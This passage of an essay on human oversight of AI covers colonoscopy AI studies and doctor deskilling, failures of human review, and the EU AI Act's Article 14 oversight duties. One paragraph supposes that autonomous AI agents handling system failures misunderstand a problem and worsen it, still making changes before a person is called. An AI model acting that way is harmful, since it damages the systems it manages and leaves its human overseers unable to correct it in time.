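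The fall is too large for chance to explain easily, but the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random. The patients examined without AI in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Naked Capitalism's editor, who introduces Gershenson's essay, goes too far in citing the result as a reason to think that doctors reviewing AI could be the worst arrangement of all, because the tools help while they are in use. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* (2025), a Danish trial with 795 patients, reports that doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it. If both results held in the same clinic, its doctors would still find more adenomas overall as long as they used AI more than about a third of the time.

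Other evidence suggests the opposite for beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors' independent work after training and found that those who had trained with AI did better on quality measures. With only six doctors, individual differences could easily explain the result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026) describes the evidence on both learning and loss of skill as scarce.

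If the loss is real, it matters more for review than the detection rates suggest. A doctor who has become worse at finding growths unaided will still confirm the spots that the AI marks, but will let through more of the growths that the AI misses, which are the errors the doctor is there to catch. The catch rate in the earlier calculation would then fall over the years while the AI's measured accuracy stayed the same, so nobody would notice unless the clinic tested its doctors without the tool.

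People who step in only rarely may also arrive too late to understand what is going on. Some engineers want AI agents to handle failures in computer systems and call a person only when they encounter something new. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases, but he fears an incident in which the agents misunderstand a problem and make it worse before anyone calls for help. The person would then have to work out both the original fault and what the agents had done about it, perhaps while they were still making changes. This is only a prediction, but in such an incident human review would fail the first three of Koopman's conditions at once.

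### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These systems include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medical devices. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output correctly, overrule or ignore it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias.

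Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but changes made that year delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle rules.

The Act sets no minimum for how many errors a reviewer must catch. A hospital could comply by training its radiologists about automation bias, but the clinicians who followed bad advice on chest X-rays had been warned even more plainly. The hospital would learn more by slipping scans with known errors into the ordinary workload and counting how many errors its radiologists corrected and how many right answers they changed.

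Article 14 sets stricter rules for systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. In most cases, nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. This should catch most careless errors, but it will help much less when two people look alike, because the resemblance that caused the false match can also mislead both reviewers.
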